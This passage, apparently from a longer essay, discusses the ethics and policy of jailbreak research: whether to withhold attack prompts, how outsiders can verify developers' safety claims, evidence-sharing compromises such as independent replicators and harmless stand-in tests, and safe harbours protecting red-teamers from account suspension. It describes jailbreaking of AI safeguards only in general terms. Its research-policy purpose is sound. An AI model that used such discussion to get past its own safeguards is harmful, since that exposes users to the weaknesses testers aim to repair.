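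Following this advice would leave users exposed to a weakness that the developer could have started repairing. A researcher can avoid most of the conflict by sending a random half of her prompts to the developer and keeping the rest for a later test. If the repair stops only the prompts that the developer saw, it has been fitted to those examples and hasn't fixed the weakness.

### Are most new jailbreak papers worth writing?

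Withholding an attack matters less if other researchers would have learned little from it. Rando (2025) argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that this is the case for most new jailbreak papers. He compares the field to the ImageNet image-recognition contest, because researchers now compete for slightly higher success rates without learning much about why models fail. They already know that safeguards can break, and a variation on a familiar trick that raises the rate by 5% only confirms it. Researchers still often test defences with one of the early automated jailbreaks rather than its slightly improved successors.

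Rando wants researchers to look for a new kind of weakness, break a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or study new products such as agents. He points to the buffer overflow, a classic software flaw. After an early article explained how to exploit it, the influential work found fundamentally different ways to exploit such flaws or ways to defend against them, and security researchers didn't write hundreds of papers on minor variations. He sees little value in showing that a small change to a jailbreak defeats the latest patch, since researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

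The version of the post on ICLR Blogposts records three objections from colleagues:

- Researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work. Rando agrees, but thinks that asking the question still helps, as does asking colleagues and reviewers.
- Even small contributions draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather these people worked on more promising problems.
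- Systems really are becoming harder to jailbreak. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the progress to complex closed systems with many components. They protect users, he says, while making it harder for outsiders to measure whether anyone has solved the basic problem.

If Rando is right, science loses little when researchers withhold the prompts from a typical jailbreak paper. The papers he prefers also support the assumption that defenders gain mainly from the pattern, because a new kind of weakness is a pattern. But those papers are harder to check without the attack. The makers of a supposedly robust defence have a strong reason to dispute a claim that somebody broke it, so a neutral person will need to see the attack.

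Small improvements are also hard to verify without the details of the attack. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and a new one on 65 of another 100. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gain of 5 points, as could the choice of grader.

Rando is judging what a paper teaches other researchers, but some tests have a different purpose. If a company announces that it has fixed a dangerous jailbreak and someone finds that a trivial variation still works, scientists learn almost nothing, but the company's customers learn that the announcement was wrong.

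### Holding developers to their safety claims

Suppose a developer says its filter blocks 99% of jailbreak attempts. A researcher replies that the filter is weak against a certain kind of request, but withholds the evidence. The developer answers that its own tests show no such weakness. A customer who has seen neither set of tests has no good way to tell who is right.

A single working jailbreak wouldn't refute the company's claim, since a filter that blocks 99% of attempts still lets some through. If the researcher succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the claim would be false for that set of attempts, but the company could still say that she had chosen ones that were unusually hard to block. To check the company's figure, someone independent has to see which requests each side used, how many attempts each made and how the model answered.

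Companies withhold this evidence as well. The Federation of American Scientists complained that neither the US government nor independent researchers could validate developers' internal red-teaming, because companies didn't release evaluations that others could reproduce. When a researcher and a company both keep their tests secret, people tend to believe whichever has the better reputation. This is usually unfair to unknown researchers and rewards companies for good publicity.

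One outside reader of the researchers' report, Katie Moussouris, could help the public judge the Fable 5 dispute without releasing the jailbreak. But Anthropic had chosen whom to ask, and a company is unlikely to choose its harshest critic.

Outside checks of this kind remain limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, in which a panel of experts grades AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, partly because of "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

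### Sharing the evidence without publishing it

Researchers can let some outsiders check their work while keeping the prompts from the public. The main methods differ in who controls access and how much outsiders can learn.

| Compromise | Who decides | Who is shut out | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on request | The researchers, or a committee that reviews requests | People without a known employer or the right contacts, and possibly critics | Nearly everything, for those who get in |
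| Independent replicators | Whoever appoints them | Everyone else | Whether trusted people got the same result |
| Delayed release | The researchers, or a rule that sets the date | Everyone until that date | Everything in the saved record, but perhaps not by rerunning the test |
| Harmless stand-ins | Whoever designs the test | Nobody | Everything about the stand-in, but not whether real dangers behave the same way |

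Access on request is the easiest arrangement to offer and to abuse. An author who has exaggerated a result has a reason to refuse the person most likely to notice, and may describe the refusal as a safety precaution. Giving the decision to a committee would help, especially if it had to explain refusals and answer within a few weeks.

Independent replicators are better suited to dangerous material because only a few people need to see it. They could grade a random sample of the answers, rerun some of the prompts and publish their findings. *Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* similarly suggests that testers show an answer to trusted people who vouch for it, or that a third party host the tests and remove the harmful parts from the results. Readers still have to trust these people, so neither the researchers nor the company whose model is under test should choose them alone.

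Delayed release lets everyone check the evidence eventually. But by the time a developer has made the old prompts useless against a hosted model, it may also have replaced the model, and then nobody can rerun the test. An open-weight model stays the same, so outsiders can repeat the test for years, but the prompts may also never become safe to release. Saving the model's answers helps in both cases. Researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash of their files with the paper, which is a short code calculated from the files that will no longer match if anyone alters them. When the files are released, readers can use the hash to confirm that they haven't been changed since the paper appeared.

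Researchers don't need to keep a test secret if it replaces dangerous requests with harmless or nearly harmless ones. StrongREJECT uses requests that the major developers forbid but whose answers a person with internet access could research within an hour, so criminals would learn little from the published answers. Nikolić and colleagues used entirely harmless questions. For one test, they reworded school maths problems to mention something dangerous, so that a model's existing safeguards would refuse them. To check that the odd wording hadn't made the problems harder, they wrote another version with unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model still solved. They published the test, and anyone can rerun it without handling a dangerous answer.

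*Legitimising AI Red-Teaming by Public* proposes that companies adopt stand-ins for their own products. A company might promise that its model will never write stories about Victorian England, and the public would try to make it do so. One commenter objected that this asks companies to pretend something trivial is a safety problem when they should be working on real threats. The author replied that a company that can prevent one kind of output is better able to prevent others. He had also conceded that a company could cheat by adding a special filter for the promised subject.

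A stand-in is good evidence about whether a general training method can make a model refuse reliably, but it shows little about a filter for biological weapons requests, which isn't built to catch questions about Victorian England. That filter has to be tested on requests close to the real danger, and the prompts and answers will then need protection.

A team can at least explain whichever compromise it chooses. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, only three of which had released specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found. For future exercises, they suggest asking who will see the reports, when and why, and asking the team to justify any detail it withholds or delays.

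### Why testers can lose their accounts

All these arrangements depend on people outside the company being able to test its model. Companies that host their models can prevent this, because a tester needs an account. A company's usage policy typically forbids users to seek harmful answers, and its terms of service allow it to close the account of anyone who breaks the policy, or to take legal action. A jailbreak test breaks the policy by design, because the tester asks for a forbidden answer to find out whether the model will give it.

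Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, say that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects. Longpre and colleagues describe people who waited for someone else to go first, chose less serious problems to avoid trouble, or shared their results only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues, so it shows how company rules can discourage research but not how often they do.

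A researcher may also withhold her prompts and publish only the attack's pattern because the full transcript would prove that she broke the company's terms. Readers can't easily distinguish this motive from concern for potential victims, and she may have both.

Researchers without contacts at the companies have the most to fear. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, Longpre said some researchers also worried that testing a company would hurt their chances of getting a job there. Official access programmes only partly solve the problem. Many researchers thought it was easier to get in if they knew someone at OpenAI, and some applicants to company programmes never heard back. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, covers seven leading developers and calls their practices inconsistent, opaque and burdensome.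 Researchers had to either wait for approval that might never come or test without it and risk losing their accounts.

### A safe harbour for testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits if they tested in good faith and followed the company's published rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Without the technical safe harbour, a company could end the research by closing a researcher's account, even if it had promised not to sue.

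Developers have good reason to hesitate before exempting researchers from suspension, because criminals can claim to be researchers. Suppose a company catches 10,000 accounts trying to jailbreak its model, and 50 of them belong to genuine testers. If it exempted everyone who said they were doing research, many of the other 9,950 would soon claim the same. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts deserve protection. The company could still suspend the rest, and its critics could apply to someone else for protection. Alternatively, companies could decide themselves but give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

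Ordinary security research already had some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that good-faith security research should not lead to criminal charges. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and because it defines such research in terms of security flaws, it may not cover testing whether a chatbot gives harmful advice. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a version of the same proposal, several companies' safe harbours had the same gap. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a condition that protects testers least when their findings embarrass the company.

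A safe harbour protects the person who runs the test but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the result. To address this, Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 a coordination centre that would pass flaw reports to every affected developer. Both measures are needed, because testers who fear losing their accounts will send the centre fewer reports, and protected testers with nowhere to report have little choice but to publish or keep quiet.

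### What protects testers in late 2026

Protection for researchers has improved since 2024, though unevenly. In January 2026 HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes as an industry framework that gives researchers clear authorisation and legal protection. Companies can adopt this shared standard instead of each writing their own, but it doesn't cover developers that haven't adopted it.

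The largest AI companies have kept tighter control, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI chooses the members of its network of outside red-teamers, commissions their work and assigns their projects. Some may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers interested in safety and misuse can also apply to a separate programme. These arrangements let OpenAI direct testers to the problems it considers most urgent and keep dangerous findings among people it has vetted. But because the company decides which problems outsiders examine, they are a poor way to check whether it has overlooked something.

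Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that jailbreak researchers might still not feel safe reporting their findings. Looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and existing safe harbours may not clearly apply because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Google says it excludes them because repairs take a long time, but that doesn't explain why a person who tests carefully and reports privately should risk losing an account.

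The clearest exception they found was Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher might sell one on the black market. That is a good argument for paying testers and for protecting more of them, including those who study subjects other than cyber attacks. For example, neither the cyber programme nor the weapons bounty covers someone testing whether Claude can be talked into encouraging self-harm.
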